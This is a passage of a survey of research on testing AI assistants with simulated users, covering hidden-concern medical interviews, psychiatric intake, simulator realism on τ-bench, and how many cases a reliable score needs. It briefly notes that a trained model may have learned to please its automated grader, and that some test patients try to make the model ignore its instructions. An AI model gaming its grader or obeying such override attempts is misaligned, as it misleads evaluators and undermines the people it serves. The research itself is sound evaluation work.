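The model may have scored low in intervention because it started promoting its assigned plan immediately, whereas its task in confirmation was to find concerns. If so, the low score is informative about ordinary use, where assistants usually have a task to complete and no instruction to look for something hidden.

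The other explanation is that the patient model makes concerns easier to unlock in long conversations. Evidence builds up over turns, so several moderately good questions can together unlock concerns that none of them mentions. The lists that models submitted afterward give some reason to suspect this. The program recorded 93.4% of concerns as revealed in Qwen-3.5-9B's long runs, but the model's lists correctly identified only 6.4% of them. Qwen may have been poor at writing lists, or the program may have marked concerns as revealed when the patient hadn't stated them clearly. Qwen's messages were also about three times as long in these runs as in the eight-turn ones, so the number of turns was not the only difference.

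Han and colleagues had an independent reviewer judge 160 moments in the clinicians' conversations without seeing the program's labels. The reviewer agreed with the program on 87.5% of them and picked the same turn for the first disclosure in 20 of 24 complete dialogues. This is good evidence that the labels make sense, but it comes from one person, and none of the 160 moments came from the long model runs with the surprising scores.

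The researchers also changed the patient model's settings and reran all 300 cases with two of the models. The confirmation score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well the submitted lists captured the right categories of concern.

| Change to the patient model | Confirmation: Doctor-R1 | Confirmation: Qwen | Intervention: Doctor-R1 | Intervention: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.23 | 15.0% | 3.0% |
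| Higher threshold for revealing (0.25) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Latest message counts more toward revealing | 0.63 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Lower threshold for addressing (0.25 instead of 0.30) | – | – | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Latest message counts more toward addressing | – | – | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| No adjustment for category of concern | 0.62 | 0.57 | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Doctor-R1 stayed ahead in every confirmation run and in all but one intervention run, where both models scored close to zero. It also stayed ahead when a different language model scored the messages. Han and colleagues think this supports the ranking, but they accept that the size of the intervention scores depends on how they designed the patient.

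The scores look fragile. Qwen's confirmation score more than doubled after every change, even the one that made the patient more guarded. Lowering the threshold for "addressed" should have made success easier, but Doctor-R1's success rate fell by half, so something other than the threshold evidently affected the result. The reruns compare only two models, so they can't show whether the clinicians would still outperform the models under the same changes. When the researchers instead kept the original conversations and recalculated the disclosures with different thresholds, every examinee did worse with a more guarded patient, and the clinicians declined least.

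The formula's origin is a more basic problem. The researchers fitted its weights to labels generated by an automated pipeline and used no data on which questions led real patients to open up. The features come from respected research on medical communication, but exactly what it takes to get an answer is the designers' estimate. People had also been willing to write about the hidden concerns on a public forum. Han and colleagues argue that people may post anonymously what they wouldn't tell their own doctor, but nobody asked the posters whether that was true of them.

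A designer could check for these problems in two ways. The first is to run an interviewer that sends every patient the same sympathetic messages, such as "That sounds hard. Can you tell me more?" If this interviewer uncovers most of the concerns, the test rewards patience. The second is to run every case twice, once with a patient who answers any question on the right topic and once with a patient whose answers the examinee must earn. An assistant that passes the first version and fails the second asks about the right topics but not in a way that gets the patient to open up. *MedConceal* uses only the second kind of patient, so it can't show whether an assistant failed because it missed the topic or because it asked badly.

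### Psychiatrists playing guarded patients

A person playing a patient can judge whether an examinee has done enough to get an answer without using a formula. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), 32 psychiatrists played the patients. Each received a role sheet with the patient's history, psychological defenses, and the conditions for revealing each fact.

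One sheet describes Connor Bradley, a 27-year-old software developer. His employer has demanded psychiatric clearance after he emailed the executives about restructuring the company. He is hostile and wants the form signed.

| Level | What Bradley reveals | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Free | His work, the employer's demand, his anger | Nothing |
| Needs a question | He sleeps one or two hours a night and trades stocks at 3 a.m. | A direct question about it |
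| Needs trust | He started high-dose steroids two weeks ago, and has palpitations and chest pressure | The examinee must acknowledge his frustration and explain the medical reason for asking |

The steroids caused his manic state. An examinee who gets only the first two levels could reasonably diagnose bipolar disorder and would miss a possible heart problem. The rule for the third level is better than an instruction such as "reveal this if you trust the doctor" because someone else reading the transcript can check whether the examinee did both things.

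The examinees were two versions of a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: the unmodified model and one the researchers had trained by trial and error on simulated consultations. Just under half of those consultations were psychiatric, and most of the rest were general medical. Each simulated patient had a mood and a tendency, such as to be truthful, to withhold information or to play things down. After each message from the examinee, a language model updated the patient's mood and tendency based on the examinee's behavior, then wrote the patient's reply.

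In the test with human players, the same psychiatrist played the same patient for both versions, at least 48 hours apart and in random order, without knowing which was which. This produced 60 pairs of text conversations. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts, also without knowing which version had produced them.

The trained version got the higher total score in 46 of the 60 pairs (77%, confidence interval 64% to 87%). Its clinical skills averaged 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, just above "satisfactory", compared with 2.32 for the untrained version. Graders gave its list of possible diagnoses a favorable rating for appropriateness in 68% of cases, compared with 33% for the untrained version. But it recommended complete and appropriate treatment in only 47% of cases, so better interviewing did not reliably lead to good treatment plans.

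The largest gains were in taking the medical history and asking about symptoms across the body. The graders saw no clear improvement in fostering a relationship with the patient, although the psychiatrists playing the patients reported more rapport. The trained version's conversations were also much longer, with a median of 60 messages against 8. The ratings don't show whether it earned more trust or just asked more questions, because they don't measure how many trust-gated facts came out. The graders' scores did not clearly rise with the extra length, which is some evidence that they weren't simply rewarding long transcripts.

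Only one psychiatrist graded each transcript, and a different psychiatrist graded the other transcript in the pair. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore can't estimate how much the scores would change with another grader. Random assignment should keep differences in strictness from systematically favoring one version, but it doesn't make individual scores reliable. The items on the clinical skills scale agreed very closely (0.96, where 1 is perfect). That can mean that they measure a single skill or, as the researchers warn, that a grader's general impression influenced every item.

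Using psychiatrists as players also had limitations. They may present symptoms in a more textbook way than real patients do, and they could probably guess which version was which from the length of the conversation.

The researchers then repeated the 60 cases with the simulated patient and had a language model grade all the conversations. The trained version's median was 60 messages with human players but only 16 with the simulated patient. Both versions scored higher with the simulated patient, and the gap between them grew from 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human players may have been harder to win over, although the two settings also used different chat interfaces. The simulation still identified the better version overall, but it was poor at predicting which cases would improve most. The correlation between the gains in the two settings was 0.14.

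### Suicidal thoughts behind another complaint

Missing a hidden fact is especially dangerous when a patient is suicidal. In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) used the same two surveys to ask about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Among people who had had suicidal thoughts, 38% of the first sample and 37% of the second, whose participants were older, had at some point avoided telling a clinician.

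Across all four topics, embarrassment was the most common reason for withholding information, given by 73% of one sample and 71% of the other. Many patients (62% and 51%) also wanted to avoid what might follow, such as taking antidepressants or seeing a therapist, and more than half of each sample did not want the information in their medical record. A gentle question may help with embarrassment, but patients who fear the consequences may also need to know what the clinician will do with the answer.

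Schmidgall and colleagues tested this situation as part of a set of 256 difficult simulated patients. Some conceal suicidal thoughts behind an unrelated complaint, or hint at them through physical symptoms and ambiguous remarks. Others invent symptoms, demand unsafe prescriptions or try to make the model ignore its instructions. A language model checked each conversation for specific failures:

| Failure | Untrained | Trained |
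|---|---|---|
| Missed or did not follow up warning signs of acute harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Did not direct a patient in a life-threatening crisis to urgent care | 30.5% | 12.9% |

The 12.9% is 33 of all 256 cases. Only patients in a crisis can count toward this failure, and many cases involved other problems, so the failure rate among patients in a crisis must have been higher. The published figures don't give a separate rate for suicidal patients. A Google model was the main grader in both training and this test, so the trained version may have learned to produce answers that this grader scores highly.

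Most of the remaining failures occurred when patients hid a crisis behind harmless-sounding physical complaints. Some patients mentioned access to lethal means in the middle of an otherwise routine medical story. The model did not follow up on these remarks, which are cues in the clinical studies' terms.

A safety filter that scans a model's messages can block a dangerous prescription, but it has nothing to block when the model fails to ask a question. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore suggest an external checklist that keeps the conversation open until the model has asked the required safety questions. This would help with patients who are waiting to be asked about suicidal thoughts. A patient who fears the consequences could still answer no, so a test of the checklist should include some simulated patients who deny suicidal thoughts the first time they are asked.

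## Whether the simulated user behaves like a person

A simulated patient who denies suicidal thoughts when first asked and admits them later may be following the script perfectly, even if real patients don't behave that way. Portrayal fidelity is how closely a simulated patient follows the script, while realism is how much they resemble a real person. *The use of simulated patients in medical education* (Cleland, Abe and Rethans, 2009) makes a similar distinction, defining simulated patients as people trained to portray a condition realistically, and only "sometimes" in a standardized way that doesn't vary from student to student.

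A player can be faithful without being realistic, and vice versa. In the resignation case, a player who gives every answer exactly as written in the table is faithful. A real employee who is sick of the job might answer "Who is the letter for?" with a long complaint about the manager. A player who did the same would be more realistic but less faithful, and might mention the permit while complaining.

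### Training people to keep to a script

*The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study* (Elias, Shields and colleagues, 2017) describes how much work it takes to make several actors play the same patient. The researchers planned to send black and white actors with hidden recorders to about 90 American doctors to find out whether the doctors treated their pain differently. All the actors played a man with lung cancer and bone pain that he rated 7 out of 10. If the white actors had seemed to be in more pain, the researchers could have mistaken a difference in acting for racial bias.

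Each actor trained for 50 hours before the first visit, learning the patient's biography, attitudes and emotions, and answers to the questions doctors were likely to ask. Once visits began, the protocol required actors to stay at or above 90% on a fidelity scale that covered factual accuracy, tone of voice, emotion and signs of pain. Trainers listened to recordings of the first 15 visits within two business days, then checked after every third visit.

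To make the patient believable, the researchers checked fidelity by asking local experts whether the role was medically and psychologically plausible, and by trying it out on clinicians who didn't know what the study was about.

Earlier examiners often assumed that trained standardized patients portrayed their cases accurately. Tamblyn's 1989 thesis, *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence*, reports what it describes as the first attempt to check this. Raters watched recordings of exams for senior medical students at one Canadian and one US university, and compared each performance with a list of the case's essential features. Across 839 encounters, only 13 of the 89 standardized patients reproduced their case accurately.

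Students also tended to get higher scores when the patient was less accurate, possibly because some players gave away information that students should have had to ask for. A player who departs from the script can therefore bias scores as well as add noise. Tamblyn also found that accuracy was related to the players' characteristics, their training and how the exam was run, so organizers could improve it.

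### An audit of an AI patient

A language model playing a patient can contradict the script or reveal something too soon. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training*, checked for these errors in 207 consultations between Chinese medical students and an AI patient. Three senior clinicians independently judged whether each of the patient's 2,350 replies answered the question, was consistent with the rest of the conversation, and disclosed information only when the student asked for it.

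About 16 of the replies (0.68%) had clear faults. The clinicians passed 99.3% of replies on disclosure and at least 99.8% on keeping to the script. However, their agreement on disclosure was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

This statistic, kappa, is low because there were so few faults to agree on. It measures how far raters do better than chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

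Suppose two raters each flag 7 of 1,000 replies as failures. If they choose the 7 at random, they will agree on about 986 replies, nearly all of them passes. If they flag the same 2 replies and each flag 5 others, they will agree on 990. That is about 4 more than chance, out of a possible 14 or so, which gives a kappa of about 0.28. Failures to keep to the script were even rarer, and the clinicians' chance-corrected agreement on that criterion was close to zero.

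The low kappa is therefore compatible with a very faithful simulated patient. But it suggests that the clinicians often disagreed about which replies revealed too much, so the audit gives stronger evidence that such replies were rare than that the clinicians could reliably spot them. A designer could test the raters by including some deliberately faulty replies.

The fault rate also looks worse when counted by conversation. Sixteen faulty replies could affect up to 16 of the 207 consultations, or 8%. In a test of hidden intent, one early disclosure can spoil the whole case. Tamblyn's result can't show whether the AI patient was more accurate than human players, because it counts players who got a whole case right, while the audit counts single replies.

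The audit also didn't check part of the script. One patient, a software engineer with appendicitis, was supposed to give shorter answers to a cold doctor and more detail to an empathetic one. He could give a cold doctor long, consistent answers and still pass both of the clinicians' checks. Neither check tested whether he talked like a real man with appendicitis.

### 451 people take over from the simulated user

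The most direct way to measure realism is to have people play the simulated user's role and compare their behavior with the simulator's. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service assistants. In each of its 165 tasks, the user, normally played by a language model, is given instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The assistant has to follow company policy and make the right changes in an airline's or shop's database.

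The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the users. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, which produced 495 conversations with the assistant, GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same users with the same assistant.

To compare them, Zhou and colleagues devised an index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores:

- **Communication style:** how long, polite, repetitive and varied the user's messages are, among other features.
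- **Information pattern:** how much the user says per message, and how early.
- **Clarification:** how often the user expresses doubt or certainty, asks questions and pushes back.
- **Reaction to errors:** how often the user shows emotion, makes accusations or tries a different approach.
- **Success rates:** how close the assistant's success with the simulated user is to its success with people, on tasks of similar difficulty.
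- **Ratings:** how closely a model's ratings of the assistant match those of the people who used it.

Each of the first four scores averages several measurements. For each measurement, the researchers compare the simulator's value, *M*, with the human value, *H*:

> similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's. The similarity is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. It would be 100 if the two rates were equal.

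For success rates, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, average the percentage-point gaps between the simulator and people, and subtract the result from 100. They treat disagreements in the ratings similarly.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the human groups with one another, so that is a more realistic target than 100. The table shows the parts of the index for people and three of the simulators:

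| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 67.1 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 45.3 | 80.0 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 67.4 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **61.7** | **62.0** |

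More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the 72.1 of GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. UserLM-8B, a small model trained specifically to imitate users, didn't do well either. It sometimes took the assistant's role and introduced itself as a customer service agent.

The overall index can mislead a designer who cares about hidden intent, because the information pattern matters much more for that purpose than style. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell short mostly on style, which includes its use of dashes. Dashes make a user sound artificial but probably don't affect whether an assistant discovers a residence permit.

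### Saying too much too soon

Zhou and colleagues found that simulators tend to supply complete information early. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer made the request, then typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the assistant asked for a name, ZIP code and order number. The assistant couldn't find the account, and the person had to try again with a user ID. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the question in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in 3 turns, compared with 8 for the person.

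On 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. UserLM-8B included an average of 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. These figures measure words and identifiers, so they are only indirect evidence of how early a user reveals a particular fact.

The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that these simulators put it in "easy mode". It succeeded less often with all four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, but the researchers attribute this to those models' failure to follow the task instructions, so a lower success rate does not by itself show that a simulator is more realistic.

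The success rates come from τ-bench's automatic check of the database, but users thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. Replacing their judgments with a model's would create a different problem, because GPT-5.1 rated the assistant 1.11 points more humanlike on a three-point scale than the users did. It was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task was done.

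The human comparison has weaknesses too. The participants were playing a role and had no real flight to catch. A language model also screened their conversations and removed those it flagged for poor role-playing or poor survey answers. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. The human comparison may therefore leave out some of the more awkward users.

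The simulated users in VagueBench are instead too guarded, because their rules forbid them to volunteer anything. A designer therefore can't assume that simulated users are generally too open or too guarded.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix their simulator's behavior by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. It then put 38% of its words in the first two messages, down from 43% and closer to the 32% for people. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, up from 7%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the assistant's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with people.

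### Different simulators and different people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested an older assistant, GPT-4o, on the shopping half of τ-bench. They first changed only the model that played the user. The assistant's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who saw only these scores might have thought the assistant had improved by nearly 9 points.

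The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each did 4 of 18 tasks. To get tasks ranging from very hard to very easy, the researchers had run each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both the assistant and the user, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

With American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time, against an average of 50% in simulation. Whether simulation underestimated or overestimated success depended on the difficulty of the task. The assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs. Across all six difficulty levels, the success rates in simulation and with people differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

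Chance probably explains some of this gap. If an assistant's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task will look impossible. The task will then look easier in almost any second test, whoever plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with a fresh set of simulated runs, which would have shown how large this effect was.

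This kind of chance can't explain the differences between groups of people, because they all did tasks from the same set. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who said they mostly used Standard American English and 39.4% of black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 of them mostly used African American Vernacular English.

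Simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American English, with an average gap of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the other group. The difference in success rates partly explains this, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated scores. The study also can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race or other differences between the groups. Among young adults in the other three countries, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

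People and simulated users also failed in different ways. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault:

| Who played the user | Assistant at fault | User at fault | Both at fault | Another cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Person | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

Real users misunderstood things, were ambiguous or did only part of what the instructions asked. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the assistant's own mistakes and too little on helping it deal with confused users.

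### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that simulated users were much more polite than people, and that changing the instructions could fix one problem while worsening another. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of African American English speakers but further from those of Standard American English speakers. Giving it an Indian name and city improved the match with Indian participants, but the equivalent change for Kenya worsened it.

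Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated conversations had about as many turns as human ones and about as many words per message. Zhou and colleagues found large differences in how message length varied, with 29% of people's messages having three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. These findings can both be true, because a person who alternates between one word and a paragraph can have the same average as a simulator that always writes a sentence. Seshadri and colleagues also told every participant to begin with a fixed line giving an email address, and didn't measure how early users revealed other facts.

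They also differ on how badly simulation predicts success. With GPT-4o as the user, the average gap was 15.1 points for Americans in *Lost in Simulation* but 9.6 in the larger study, which used more tasks, a newer assistant and a measure of difficulty less affected by chance. Only the larger study reports the average gap between its groups of people, which was 8.1 points, so a simulator that is 10 points off may be almost as good a guide to success rates as another group of people.

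Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a success rate that was 10.1 points off, although its behavior was among the least humanlike. Humanlike behavior and an accurate success rate evidently don't always go together. However, success at returning an air purifier depends partly on policy and database work. A test of hidden intent depends almost entirely on what the user says and when, so unrealistic behavior could matter more there.

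### Do unrealistic users invalidate the test?

The case against simulated users has four premises:

1. The test is supposed to show which assistant will serve real users best.
2. Simulated users behave differently from real ones.
3. The differences change the assistants' scores.
4. They change some assistants' scores more than others, so the test can pick the wrong assistant.

There is strong evidence that simulated users behave differently from people, and reasonable evidence that this changes scores. But neither study shows that it puts the wrong assistant first, because each had people talk to only one assistant. If simulated users added ten points to every assistant's score, the scores would be too high but the ranking would be correct. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

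A defender of standardized tests could also dispute the purpose stated in the first premise. A script gives up some realism to compare assistants fairly, so that their scores don't depend on which users they happened to get.

This is a good reason to give every assistant the same user, but that user doesn't have to be polite, fluent and forthcoming. A designer could write one user who answers in fragments and another who misreads questions, and give both to every assistant. This takes more runs but keeps the comparison fair. The defense also works only for comparisons. If a developer says that an assistant will catch 80% of permit problems, that is a prediction about real users, and a fair ranking of assistants doesn't support it.

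Realistic variety is hard to produce, as the failed instructions for GPT-5-mini show. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulators play a generic user when the description of the person is incomplete. In its method, a model describes a real user from a transcript, a simulator plays that user, and a judge identifies where the two conversations differ. The model then rewrites the description.

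One round of this raised the average similarity to the original user from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10. In this evaluation, GPT-5.4 mini played both the user and the assistant and judged the result, although the researchers also checked its judgments against human preferences. The method could help a designer write a believable terse or confused user. But the designer couldn't use it to learn how people hide a gambling debt they never mention, because the debt won't appear in the transcript.

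### Assistants trained with simulated users

Stronger evidence that a simulated user can favor the wrong assistant comes from a training experiment. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on what real people had written to chatbots.

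The researchers then tested the assistants with simulated users and 283 people. Each person chose a writing task, such as a blog post. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the user based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' score with the role-playing user (out of 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
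| Judges' score with the user based on real messages (out of 100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Tests with the role-playing user did not match people's judgments. In those tests, both trained assistants seemed to improve by about 20 points and scored nearly the same. People saw no clear difference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the role-playing user, but they preferred the one trained with the more realistic user. That assistant also won 57.3% of direct comparisons with the other trained assistant.

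Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing user more realistic by starting with a real person's first message or adding a personality. On WildBench, a set of real requests to chatbots, these changes produced better assistants, but not as good as those trained with a simulated user based on real messages. Using a larger model for the role-playing user produced no clear further gain. For the simulated user trained on real messages, switching from a medium-sized model to a larger one raised the resulting assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant from 68.4% to 75.0%. WildBench's requests come from the same collection as those real messages, which may have favored this approach, but the trial with people doesn't have that problem.

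A role-playing user can be useful for training. The assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues trained to ask about photographs also did better with real people, perhaps because its task had a definite set of missing details. Suh and colleagues measured which replies people preferred, not whether the assistant discovered anything, and their results from a small model may not apply to a leading one. Their finding is also most relevant to assistants trained with the kind of user in the test, since other assistants have had no chance to adapt to that user's habits.

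UserLM-8B also learned from real users' messages, and its poor result in the customer-service study may be due to the task. A τ-bench user has to keep track of order numbers, preferences and fallback plans, and UserLM-8B was bad at following such instructions. Suh and colleagues gave their simulated user only a general goal, such as rewriting a text concisely, and let the conversation develop. A script for hidden intent is just as demanding as a τ-bench script, and Suh and colleagues didn't test whether their more realistic user could keep a fact back until the assistant asked the right question.

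## How many cases a reliable score needs

Doing well on one case is a weak predictor of doing well on the next, a problem that examiners in medical education call case specificity. Suppose two assistants are tested with a good script for the resignation letter and a realistic user to play it, and only one asks about the permit. That assistant did better on this letter, but the other might do better when a user wants a household budget and is hiding a gambling debt.

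### The discovery of case specificity

The psychologist Arthur Elstein and his colleagues found case specificity while looking for a general reasoning process that made experts good and that schools could teach. In the 1970s, they watched physicians and medical students interview standardized patients while thinking aloud. The work led to *Medical Problem Solving*, a book Elstein (1978) edited. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) summarizes the results. Physicians thought of a few possible diagnoses early in the interview, then gathered information to test them. Students did the same, and the experts differed only in having better ideas about the diagnosis. Success on one case also did not predict success on another.

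Vu and Barrows (1994), in *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments*, report that performance varied between cases even when they came from the same specialty, involved the same disease with different complaints, or involved the same complaint with different diseases. *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates*, a trial of a teaching method, gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between scores on two cases, where 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicts the other.

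Many examiners were reluctant to give up the idea of a general skill. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes Christine McGuire, who complained in 1985 that they were still pursuing "that chimera" despite "a mind-numbing torrent of studies" with the same result.

The usual explanation for why performance varies between cases is that solving a case depends on knowing about that particular problem. Elicitation also takes some of this knowledge. Anyone can ask "How has it been tough for you?", but only an assistant that knows something about the problem will see that a remark about permit paperwork is worth following up. In the exam data, interpersonal skills appear to vary even more between cases than clinical skills do.

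### Agreement on one case and consistency across cases

If two judges read the resignation conversation and both give the assistant full marks, their agreement can't show how the assistant would handle the gambling debt, because they read only the resignation conversation.

Vu and Barrows found that trained raters using detailed checklists agreed fairly well when scoring the same performance (0.68 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect), though agreement also depends on the type of rating scale. Whole exams were less reliable, mostly around 0.50 to 0.60, largely because examinees did well on some cases and badly on others. They cite a 1990 recommendation by van der Vleuten and Swanson to use more cases, with fewer raters on each, when few raters are available.

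Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, combined 188 reliability estimates from 39 studies. The average was 0.78 for items scored within one station and 0.66 for scores across stations. Interpersonal skills were scored more reliably than clinical skills within a station but less reliably across stations. An examinee can therefore seem consistently good or bad with people in one conversation and quite different in the next. If elicitation follows the same pattern as other interpersonal skills, a test of it needs more cases than a test of diagnosis.

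Brannick and colleagues also found that exams with more examiners per station tended to be more reliable, so a second rater helps. A designer choosing between another rater and another case needs to know how much error each would remove.

### Calculating the number of cases

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, provides a way to calculate how many cases a reliable score needs. It divides the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean, among the things that make scores differ.

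Suppose several assistants each handle the same set of cases, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 5. The scores vary because some assistants are better overall, which is what the designer wants to measure. They also vary because some cases are harder for everyone, but this doesn't affect the ranking, since every assistant gets the same cases. An assistant may also do better or worse on a particular case than you would expect from its overall ability and the case's difficulty. The variance from this third source is called examinee-by-case variance, and it measures case specificity.

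The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between examinees. For *n* cases, it is:

> G = V(examinee) / ( V(examinee) + V(examinee × case) / *n* )

*V* stands for variance. Adding cases leaves the real differences alone and shrinks the error, because lucky and unlucky cases partly cancel out.

In an invented example, the examinee variance is 0.05 and the examinee-by-case variance is 0.30. The coefficient is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30/8) = 0.57 with 8 cases and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30/24) = 0.80 with 24 cases. The last column of the table below shows how often the better of two randomly chosen assistants would get the higher score, if abilities and errors follow bell curves.

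| Cases | Generalizability coefficient | Better assistant scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 72% |
| 8 | 0.57 | 77% |
| 24 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 54 | 0.90 | 90% |

The reliability of 0.14 for a single case is also the expected correlation between any two cases, and it falls within the range reported for clinical cases. Examiners often treat a reliability of 0.80 as the minimum for an exam, although licensing exams may need more. Even at 0.80, the test would rank the two assistants in the wrong order about 15% of the time.

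The same method can compare adding raters with adding cases. Suppose that 0.06 of the 0.30 comes from differences between raters. Having two raters score each of 8 cases halves that part and raises the coefficient from 0.57 to 0.60. Having one rater score each of 16 cases takes the same number of ratings but raises the coefficient to 0.73.

These calculations count separate situations. The four versions of the resignation case are closer to one case than to four, because they share an opening message and a cue, and an assistant that knows about work permits has an advantage in all of them. A designer who wants 24 cases with four versions each has to write 96 scripts.

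The coefficient also depends on which assistants are tested. If they were more alike, with a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the same 24 cases would give a coefficient of only 0.44.

### What real exams achieve

van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, compared reliability by testing time, which is what an exam organizer has to pay for:

| Method | 1 hour | 2 hours |
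|---|---|---|
| OSCE with standardized patients | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Oral exam about patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Oral exam about one real patient the student has just seen | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Unannounced standardized patients | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The OSCE's reliability was 0.82 after four hours of testing and 0.90 after eight. Each row of the table comes from a single study, and the studies had different designs, so van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against using the table to pick the most reliable method. They conclude instead that all the methods need a lot of testing time, and that the highly standardized ones don't need noticeably less. They think the OSCE became more reliable than older exams mainly because students met many short cases and many examiners, and that standardization mattered much less.

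A designer would probably get a more reliable ranking by writing ten adequate scripts than by spending a month perfecting one. But adding cases only averages out errors that differ from case to case. It won't help if the simulated user gives away the hidden fact in every case.

A Korean study shows how easily a designer can misread the variances. Five medical schools had to cut their joint exam from 12 cases to 8 for lack of resources. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the scores of 439 students over four days, with a different set of cases each day. The reliability coefficients were 0.69 to 0.71, and the researchers had set 0.70 as acceptable.

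Park and colleagues also concluded that adding checklist items to each case would improve reliability more than adding cases, because cases accounted for at most 2% of the variance. However, that 2% measures how much the cases differed in difficulty, which doesn't affect the ranking of students who all took the same cases. The student-by-case variance does affect it, and at 1.7% to 2.6% of the total, it was larger than the variance between students, which was 1.1% to 1.5%. Most of the rest came from individual checklist items, and an exam with about 160 items averages much of that out.

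Putting the first day's variances into the formula reproduces the published coefficient of 0.71. Doubling the number of items in each of the 8 cases would raise it to about 0.76. Doubling the number of cases instead, with the original number of items in each, would give the same total number of items but raise the coefficient to about 0.83. The original 12 cases would have given about 0.79. The researchers' advice therefore gives less reliable scores, though it may still suit their budget, since they estimated that two more cases would take 32 more physician examiners.

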